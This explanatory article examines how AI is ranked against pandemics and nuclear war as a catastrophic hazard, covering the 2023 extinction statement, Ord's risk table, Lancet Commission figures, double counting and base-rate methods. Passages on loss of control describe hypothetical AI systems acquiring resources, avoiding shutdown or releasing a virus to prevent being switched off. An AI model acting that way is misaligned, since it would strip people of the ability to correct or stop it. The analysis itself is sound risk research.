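# How ranking AI against pandemics and nuclear war shapes priorities and funding for AI safety

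## What it means to rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war

A hazard ranking orders possible sources of catastrophe by how probable they are, how much harm they would do, or both. Since 2023, researchers, funders and officials have listed advanced artificial intelligence (AI) alongside two older entries, pandemics and nuclear war, to argue for AI safety. This term covers research, testing and policy that aim to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The best-known text in that argument is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

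More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. TIME, in *Dan Hendrycks*, later put the number at more than 500. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). A few signatories had worked on the other hazards, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who ran a centre on strategic weapons. But computer scientists and technology executives dominate the top of the list,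 and their expertise covers AI, not pandemics or nuclear war.

The sentence doesn't give a probability or a date, rank the hazards, or propose a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that it was kept short deliberately, to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do. The brevity also let readers take it as a stronger claim than the one the signatories had signed. The Center for AI Safety said in the headline of its own press release that AI's extinction risk is "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose paraphrased the sentence as "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The philosopher Toby Ord, in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), recalled it as a call to take AI as seriously as nuclear warfare. The word "alongside" is weaker than any of these, since a town council can list flooding and burglary as priorities alongside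 each other without believing that they do equal damage.

### Three uses of the comparison

People who compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war may be claiming that AI belongs in the same class of hazard, ranking the three hazards, or giving a numerical estimate for each. They need more evidence to rank the hazards than to class them together, and still more to give numerical estimates.

Placing AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war requires only that AI could plausibly do harm on that scale and that the chance is not negligible. The 2023 signatories claim no more than this. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a *Lancet* study that names malicious use of AI and nuclear war together as extinction threats this century, though the likelihood of both remains low.

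Roose observed in 2023 that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause the disruption they feared. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord offers a historical precedent for worrying before the mechanism is known. People feared from 1945 that nuclear weapons might end humanity, but it took 38 years for Carl Sagan and other scientists to work out how this could happen, through soot that blocks sunlight and causes a "nuclear winter". Ord thinks the early worriers were not wildly mistaken, because they had noticed a destructive power thousands of times greater than any before it. The precedent is weaker than it looks, both because ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, judges that even a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, and because no one ever finds a mechanism for many other fears.

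Ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war also raises the question of what hazard "AI" refers to. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the term is too imprecise to name a hazard. Ord partly agrees. He says calling AI the threat is a bit like calling biology the threat, when the real danger is a particular bioweapon in the hands of a particular group.

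Ranking the hazards requires knowledge of all of them, because an argument about AI alone can't show whether nuclear war is worse, but it doesn't require numbers. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but had not signed the statement when it came out. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he regards any estimate of AI doom as a wild guess but still thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The two remarks imply opposite rankings without giving figures.

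A ranking doesn't show how far apart the risks are. Someone who knows only that AI is riskier than nuclear war can't tell whether it is slightly riskier or a hundred times riskier. Numerical probabilities also make it possible to calculate the expected benefit of reducing a risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) estimates that a 0.1% reduction in the probability of extinction by AI would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is one thousandth of the world's population.

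The basis for the numbers is questionable. Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios reported that he also told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is making "a wild guess". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that he gave a personal estimate of more than 50 per cent in 2024. Someone with any of these views could sign the 2023 sentence in good faith.

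Advocates can also make their case without comparing AI to pandemics or nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Rankings and probability estimates must refer to a specific outcome, and newcomers easily confuse the outcomes used in this field. Extinction risk is the probability that a hazard kills all humans within a stated period. Existential risk is the probability of either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, for instance through an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Some official texts use "existential" to mean extinction alone.

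A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or severely sets back civilisation, but the term means little without a specified threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh records two: Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of 10 per cent of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it easily meets the first threshold but not the second.

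A hazard's rank can depend on whether the list is of global catastrophes or extinction risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that over five billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States; another team predicts less soot and milder effects. If the first estimate is right, nuclear war ranks near the top of any list of global catastrophes but may still rank low on a list of extinction risks.

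The 2023 sentence falls on both sides of this distinction. Its signatories refer to "extinction" from AI but call pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", a looser phrase that doesn't commit them to believing that either could kill everyone. The Center has since retitled the page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Everyday usage is even less careful. Gowers uses "x-risk", normally short for existential risk of any kind, to mean extinction by AI alone, and different speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

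### Ord's table

The best-known attempt to give every hazard a number is Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. "Unaligned" AI, in the first row, roughly means AI that pursues goals at odds with human values.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Relative to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
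| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 100 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 33 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | equal |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | equal |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | a thousandth |

The total is about 1 in 6, including several further rows for unforeseen hazards and other risks. Pandemics appear twice, and Ord rates the engineered kind as over 300 times as likely as the natural kind to cause the catastrophe. He reasons that natural selection does not favour a germ that wipes out its hosts, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult may be trying to create one. How AI compares with pandemics in this table therefore depends on which kind of pandemic is meant.

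Ord's 10 per cent figure for AI is the product of two estimates, as he explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. Both estimates are subjective probabilities, based on his degree of belief rather than a measured frequency.

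Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep these "subjective estimates" separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that he did not expect his arguments to compel a reader to accept them. He offers the estimates as orders of magnitude, and writes in the table's caption that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

That allowance is large enough to reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics. Dividing the AI figure by 3 gives 1 in 30, and multiplying the engineered pandemic figure by 3 gives 1 in 10. AI would still rank above nuclear war, because the lowest AI figure is eleven times the highest nuclear one. But the forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for such a subject and suspected that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude remains appropriate. If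 the estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the lowest AI figure and the highest nuclear one would both be 1 in 100.

In his book, Ord replies to sceptics that even someone who put the AI risk at 1 in 100 would have to treat it as a key global priority. This is a good defence of putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't support the order of the ranking, since at 1 in 100 AI would fall below engineered pandemics.

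The table has further limits as a guide to spending. The total of 1 in 6 assumes that people will recognize the dangers and act; if they carried on as they were, Ord's guess was 1 in 3. A hazard may therefore rank low partly because Ord expects others to deal with it. MichaelA adds that the figures cover the scale of each problem but not how tractable or neglected it is. He also could not tell what "unaligned AI" covers. If Ord left out cases in which a power-hungry person directs an obedient system, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10.

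Other critics think the estimates in the top two rows are too high. *Critical Review of The Precipice* points to flaws and omissions in Ord's account and argues for significantly lower estimates of the risk from both AI and engineered pandemics. On pandemics, ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 with an earlier paper by Snyder-Beattie and Millett, who judged the likelihood of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low", though not impossible. Some of that gap may be because Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

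Ord has since returned to the numbers without replacing them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he repeated the figures for the main hazards and said that none had "moved that far". He said that climate risk had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States close to expiry. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear trend. In November 2025, in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" and said that AI posed the most risk of any hazard, especially for this decade.

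In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world, was 2038. In 2020 he had given only an even chance of something similar within the century. If that chance is now close to 100 per cent and the second factor is still 20 per cent, their product is close to 1 in 5. This figure is calculated from Ord's remarks and is not his own revised estimate, and he may well have changed his mind about the second factor too.

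### Two meanings of "reference class"

The evidence behind the rows of Ord's table differs greatly, although the rows look alike. The term "reference class" helps explain why, but its two senses need to be kept separate. In arguments about priorities, it means the risks people group AI with, here pandemics and nuclear war. In statistics, it means the set of past cases people group an event with to estimate its probability. The event's base rate is how often it has happened within that set.

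Humanity's survival so far is evidence about the extinction risk from natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk must be far smaller than 1 per cent a century. Nobody can do this calculation for a machine more intelligent than humanity, because people have never lived alongside one.

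The 2023 signatories listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but that does not turn evidence about those hazards, such as the death toll of past pandemics, into evidence about AI. A separate difficulty, the reference class problem, is deciding which past cases, if any, can stand in for the missing record of AI catastrophes.

### The order of the work

Someone who has to make a ranking, or judge one, can take the steps in this order.

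1. Fix the outcome, the time span and the boundaries between hazards. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ord's 1 in 10 is for existential catastrophe within a century. The figures look alike and describe different events. A virus that terrorists design with an AI's help also needs a row of its own, or a rule about which row it belongs to.
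2. Choose the past cases from which to draw a probability, or accept that there are none close enough.
3. Collect estimates from experts and forecasters, and find out how they arrived at them.
4. Place the hazards side by side even though the evidence is unequal. Astronomers believe they have found every near-Earth asteroid more than ten kilometres across and can plot where each is going; the AI figure is one philosopher's degree of belief.
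5. Turn the ranking into a spending decision. This takes facts that no table of probabilities contains, above all how much money and work a hazard already receives and how much good the next sum would do.

Governments and philanthropic funders have been making such decisions since 2023, whether or not they took the earlier steps. Their budgets are the place to look for the comparison's effect.

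## Fixing the outcome, the time span and the boundaries between hazards

People who agree on every probability can still rank AI, pandemics and nuclear war in different orders if they count different harms, consider different time spans, or draw the boundaries between hazards in different places.

### The outcome: obesity beside nuclear war

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of global threats that ranked obesity above nuclear war in preventable damage. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report at the World Health Summit in Berlin after three years of work led by Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation.

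The Commission named 17 threats and forecast that each would cause at least one billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Is The World Ending?* A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, so the threshold is about twice the harm of that pandemic. The Commission counts only nuclear war and malicious AI as extinction threats. Dockrill (2026) lists the other fifteen in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, including smoking, air pollution, conventional war and naturally occurring pandemics. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives figures for six of the 17.

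| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 | Extinction risk by 2100, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | No |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | No |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | No |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | Yes |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | Yes |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | No |

"Amenable" means that policy could still prevent the loss. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future for each threat, and the amenable burden is the difference between them. For climate change, warming is about 1.8°C in the best future and 4.4°C in the worst.

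This measure can rank a smaller problem above a larger one. Suppose one disease would cause 30 billion DALYs in its worst future and 28 billion in its best, while another would cause 12 billion and 2 billion. The first is a much larger problem, but it has only 2 billion amenable DALYs, while the second has 10 billion. A hazard that nobody could reduce would score zero, however deadly it was.

The figures for nuclear war and AI also take into account the probability of these events. Europa Press reports that action to prevent nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths. This is an average over many possible futures without a nuclear war and a few with a terrible one, not a forecast of a war that kills 133 million people. For example, a 2.7 per cent chance of a war that kills five billion people has about the same average toll.

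A similar rough calculation, not the Commission's own, shows how a threat that could end humanity can rank below obesity. If extinction cost nine billion people 40 healthy years each, the loss would be 360 billion DALYs. The Commission took its extinction figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI specialists put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. That gives an expected loss of 10.8 billion DALYs. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, put the chance at 0.4 per cent, which gives 1.4 billion. Both are lower than the 23.1 billion for obesity, which is already occurring.

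The DALY also gives extinction less weight than many people who worry about it would accept. The count stops in 2100, so it leaves out the generations who would have lived after that. Dockrill reports that some of the benefit from education comes from slower population growth, since people who are never born can't lose healthy years. Someone concerned with existential risk sees the absence of future people as much of what makes extinction bad. On that view, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, the loss is so large that even slightly reducing a small probability of extinction is extremely valuable. Someone who holds that view shouldn't rank hazards by DALYs to 2100, though a health minister planning hospitals probably should.

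The choice of outcome changes the size of the gaps between hazards' estimated risks, as well as their order. Ord's table makes AI 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the Commission's figure for AI is only 11 per cent above its figure for nuclear war. Both rank AI higher, but a funder who split money between the two in proportion to these figures would give nuclear work about 1 per cent under Ord's list and 47 per cent under the Commission's.

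Even a definition of extinction needs a threshold for the number of survivors. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the Commission's scenario of extinction through nuclear war and famine leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000, so it would not count as extinction by this standard.

### The time span: a single danger and a standing one

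Suppose AI carries a one-time 10 per cent risk of killing a tenth of humanity, confined to the next 20 years, as people first build systems more capable than themselves. Suppose nuclear war carries a 0.2 per cent annual risk of the same outcome for as long as the arsenals exist. Both risk figures are invented.

The chance of at least one such war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ, or one minus the chance of getting through every year without one. Over 20 years the chance is about 4 per cent, which makes AI more than twice as risky as nuclear war. Over 100 years it is 18 per cent, which makes nuclear war nearly twice as risky as AI. The order changes after about 53 years, even though the underlying estimates for both hazards stay the same.

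The right period depends on the decision. Someone who wants to prevent the AI catastrophe in this example has 20 years to do it, and work that starts later is useless. The nuclear risk will still be there in 2050, although each year of delay carries another 0.2 per cent risk. A diplomat drafting a treaty to last for generations has good reason to look at the longer period.

When forecasts cover different periods, the probability for a shorter period sets a minimum for any longer period that contains it. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by AI within a decade at over 10 per cent, so his figure for the century must be at least as high. Anderson notes that Hubinger's figure for the decade is over three times what the Commission's AI specialists gave for the whole century. If anything, this understates the disagreement, because Hubinger's figure excludes the risk after the first ten years.

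Converting the risk over a long period into the risk over a shorter one is harder, because the risk may not be constant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes forecasts of pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 and derives the annual risks they imply. Both subject experts and superforecasters expected the annual risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, and to fall again after 2050. Between the first two periods, the experts' annual figure nearly doubled, rising by 0.17 percentage points, while their figure for natural pandemics rose by about half, or 0.07 points. If these forecasts are right, a planner who spread the century's risk evenly would prepare too little for the 2030s and 2040s.

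The end date also affects where climate change ranks. Europa Press reports that the losses from high emissions would keep accumulating after 2100, and according to Cribb, the Commission sees a real extinction risk from climate change only in later centuries. A list that ran to 2300 might well put climate change in the top tier.

### The boundaries: counting the same deaths twice

AI may cause a catastrophe through another hazard, such as a pathogen or a nuclear exchange. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe that involves AI and a 2 per cent chance of one from an engineered pandemic. Both figures include a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic pandemic from a pathogen that somebody used AI to design. The chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is 3 + 2 − 1, or 4 per cent. Adding the two figures gives 5 per cent because it counts the shared 1 per cent twice.

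| Where the shared 1% goes | AI | Engineered pandemics | AI-designed pathogens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 3% | 1% | | 4% |
| Under pandemics | 2% | 2% | | 4% |
| In a row of its own | 2% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Under both | 3% | 2% | | 5%, which is wrong |

AI leads by three to one under the first rule and ties under the second. If the shared part were larger than 1 per cent, counting it under pandemics would put pandemics ahead. The third rule is the safest because readers can see the overlap and reassign it.

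Dockrill reports that the Commission counted bioweapons made with AI as malicious AI and listed natural pandemics separately. His full list has no entry for pathogens that people engineer without AI, although engineered pandemics come second in Ord's table. Anyone comparing "pandemics" across the two rankings would therefore be comparing different hazards.

The Commission's AI category is also wider than its name suggests. The pathways Cribb reports include the design of plague organisms, attacks on governments and financial systems, the spread of AI-generated falsehoods into medicine and food, and loss of control to an artificial general intelligence, which could happen without human malice. A broad category tends to rank higher than a narrow one simply because more can go wrong inside it.

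The Commission also used judgement in choosing which hazards to exclude. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, which Murray considered too early to include, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*. Nobody has made mirror life yet, and its danger is hard to quantify. Much the same is true of an AI that escapes human control, which the Commission did include.

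The familiar health threats also overlap. Dockrill warns that their burdens can't be added together, because the Commission calculated each one separately. A stroke in an obese patient with high blood pressure could count toward both conditions.

### AI as an amplifier, and loss of control as a separate hazard

The example with 3 and 2 per cent assumed that AI should be counted as a separate hazard. Some specialists think AI mainly makes older hazards worse. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, spent 18 months consulting experts on AI's links to nuclear, biological, cyber and military risk. It concluded in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist".

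Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a similar case in 2022 with a term from Ord's book. An "existential risk factor" makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it is not a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could drive the combatants to build or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that AI can be a risk factor even when it is far from human-level, for instance if a race between states for better AI raises the chance of armed conflict.

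If AI amplifies other hazards, its contribution is the total risk with AI minus the total risk without it. Suppose AI raises the annual risk of nuclear war from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. A list sorted by the means of killing would put all 0.3 per cent under nuclear war and none under AI, even though AI accounts for a third of the risk. A list sorted by cause would put 0.2 per cent under nuclear war and 0.1 per cent under AI. Both lists are correct, but a funder could see only from the second that work on AI could prevent some nuclear wars.

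The rival view is that loss of control is a separate hazard. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of human control over AI separately from malicious use. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the reasoning that a capable system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. People who find this convincing treat the AI as an actor, while those who see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to steam or electricity, think the actors will still be people and institutions.

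The two sides disagreed directly over an assessment by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who looked for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. He described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the means hardly matter, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it and the AI could take as long as it needed. It adds that past genocides show how little technology it takes to kill a population that is already in someone's power.

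This is a fair objection to any attempt to rule out extinction by going through a list of weapons. But it assumes that humans have already lost control, and the main dispute is whether they will. An AI might also need one of the older hazards, or a credible threat of it, to take control.

The choice of outcome settles part of this disagreement. A list of extinction risks includes a loss of control over AI only if everyone then dies, and it makes sense to ask how they would die. A list of existential risks also includes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, which needs its own row because it would not fit under pandemics or nuclear war.

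For the cases in between, it helps to ask who the actor is, as the Federation's report suggests. A terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help belongs in the overlap between AI and pandemics, while an AI system that releases a virus to stop people from shutting it down belongs under loss of control. Better disease surveillance would help against both viruses, but it wouldn't bring the AI system back under control.

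### How much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

Forecasters have estimated one part of the overlap between AI and pandemic risk. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated it again on the assumption that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

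The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent for the year, rising to 1.5 per cent if an LLM could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. The extra 1.2 percentage points are AI's contribution as an amplifier, and the comparison between hazards depends heavily on where they are counted. Counting them under pandemics makes the pandemic figure five times as large, while counting them under AI leaves pandemics at 0.3 per cent and gives AI four times that amount.

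The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate for this case was 1.25 per cent, slightly lower than for the test score. This is odd, because amateurs who can make influenza seem much more alarming than an AI that does well on a test. The medians are probably too rough for such a small difference to mean anything.

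Most participants thought that LLMs would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. That does not by itself show that the risk is now 1.5 per cent a year, because the experts were presumably treating the test score as a sign that LLMs would help people in a real laboratory. A later trial measured that help directly.

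Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 5.2 per cent of the LLM group completed all three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The median forecaster had predicted 27 per cent for the LLM group and 12 per cent for the other. The result is evidence against a large effect, but only about four people in the LLM group and five in the other completed the tasks, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, or about the stronger models that companies have released since.

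Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, including virologists and biosecurity experts, to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and asked again after revealing the result. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Most kept or lowered their estimates, but nine raised them. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a two-hundredfold spread that the median does not show. By the forecasters' own estimates, their median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed.

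None of these figures can go straight into a table like Ord's. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people falls far short of even the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths. Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that do a trillion dollars of damage, and they included accidental laboratory leaks, which can happen without AI or terrorists.

The 2025 study is more useful for deciding what to do. In the scenario where amateurs make influenza, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law also required firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The first safeguard is a task for AI safety and the second for biosecurity, so a funder who treats AI-designed pathogens only as an AI risk may overlook the screening of DNA sales.

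## Choosing a reference class to estimate the probability

After deciding what to measure and over what period, a forecaster can look for past cases to count. But every event belongs to many classes, and these can give different probabilities. The logician John Venn described this reference class problem in 1866. In his example, an Englishman with consumption might move to Madeira. If most English people who move there get worse, but most consumptives who move there get better, neither figure is enough to decide whether he should go.

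The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that would be English consumptives in Madeira. If nobody has counted them, Reichenbach's view implies that nobody can infer anything from the two broader classes. But *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that people can often still draw a reasonable and informative conclusion.

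In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that each of the main interpretations of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency.

### Pandemics: a long record that stops short of extinction

Pandemics have the longest record of the three hazards. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* covers 2,500 years and sorts records of epidemics into three levels by their consequences, with 212 records in level 1, 652 in level 2 and 912 in level 3. That averages about one record every twelve years for level 1 and one every three years for level 3. The estimated frequency of epidemics therefore depends on which consequences are counted, and a regional epidemic is far less severe than a global catastrophe.

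Larger disasters are so rare that analysts group several kinds together to find a pattern. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 since 1500, including famines, or about one every nine years. Among those that killed at least 1 per cent of the population, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is roughly ten times as rare. One that kills 10 per cent happens about once in five centuries, a chance of about 18 per cent in any given century. But the rate appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every kind of catastrophe, even famines, which better technology should have made less common. The most likely reason is that people kept better records.

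This pattern must break down somewhere between the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone, though no historical cases show where. If it held all the way to extinction, an event that killed everyone would be ten times as rare as one that killed a tenth, happening once in 5,000 years, or about 2 per cent a century. By the reasoning that Ord applies to natural hazards, humanity could hardly have survived this long at that rate.

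For engineered pandemics, the nearest equivalent is the much shorter record of biological attacks. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) adapts an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that assumes a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. The adapted estimate is about a 1 in 90,000 chance per year that bioterrorism kills eight billion people, and about 1 in 380,000 that a wartime attack does. Together these come to roughly 1 in 700 per century, about 24 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe. No attack has killed anywhere near that many people, so the result depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Past attackers also lacked today's tools for engineering pathogens, so their record may understate the risk.

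### Nuclear war: 81 years without an attack

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a run of years like this into a probability. It needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the annual chance before anyone looks at the record. Under a uniform prior, every annual chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible, and the chance of an attack in the next year after *n* years without one is 1/(*n* + 2). After 81 years, that is 1 in 83, or 1.2 per cent.

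The calculation for a century must account for how each further year without an attack would lower the estimate. The chance of avoiding an attack in the first year is 82/83, in the second 83/84, and so on up to 181/182 in the hundredth. Multiplied together, these fractions cancel to 82/182, or 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one attack is 55 per cent.

The Jeffreys prior is a common alternative that gives more weight to annual chances near 0 and 100 per cent. With it, the chance is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 0.6 per cent, for the next year and 33 per cent for the century.

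Both calculations leave out 1945 itself. Someone who counts every calendar year of the nuclear age has 82 years, one of which contained attacks.

| Years counted | Prior | Chance of an attack next year | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 2026, no attacks | Jeffreys | 0.6% | 33% |
| 1946 to 2026, no attacks | Uniform | 1.2% | 55% |
| 1945 to 2026, one year with attacks | Jeffreys | 1.8% | 70% |
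| 1945 to 2026, one year with attacks | Uniform | 2.4% | 80% |

This is a wide range of estimates to draw from the same history, but most decisions would be the same across it. A government that would prepare for a nuclear attack if the probability were 80 per cent should probably also prepare if it were 33 per cent.

All four rows also give every year equal weight, so 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, counts the same as 1992. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton has compared forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern American presidential election from only the contests held before the electoral reform of 1804. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus could take current events into account, and in January 2024 they gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear detonation in war before 2050, or about 1.3 per cent a year. This is close to the uniform figure, but the agreement is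 only weak confirmation because many of those forecasters presumably started from the same record.

### From a nuclear attack to extinction

The disagreement becomes far wider when the outcome is extinction, for which there are no past cases. Ord gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. An analyst who does contract work on food supply after disasters reached a very different answer in 2024 by multiplying three numbers for a typical year between 2025 and 2050:

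- a 1.31 per cent chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from the Metaculus forecast;
- a 4.22 per cent chance that the world then can't produce enough calories, from a simulation of how many bombs would explode, how many would hit cities and how much soot would reach the stratosphere;
- a one in a million chance that humanity then dies out.

The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion a year, or 1 in 18 million a century, 18,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Part of the gap is because Ord also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A nuclear war could do other lasting damage that a count of extinctions would miss, for example by leaving one dictatorship dominant just as powerful AI arrives.

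Much of the rest of the gap comes from the third number, which depends on the choice of reference class. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in an average year is about one in a million. The analyst applied this rate to people in a famine. One reader objected that the million years covers good times as well as bad, and that a species whose food has just run out must be in more danger than usual. The analyst answered that humans normally produce far more food than they need, so they resemble an ordinary mammal only during a shortage.

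The answer has some force, but it does little to settle the number. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that if a war put the largest modelled amount of soot into the stratosphere, the chance of human extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Using that range for the third number would multiply the annual risk by 10 to 100, though Oman's guess was for a worse winter than the analyst's threshold for famine.

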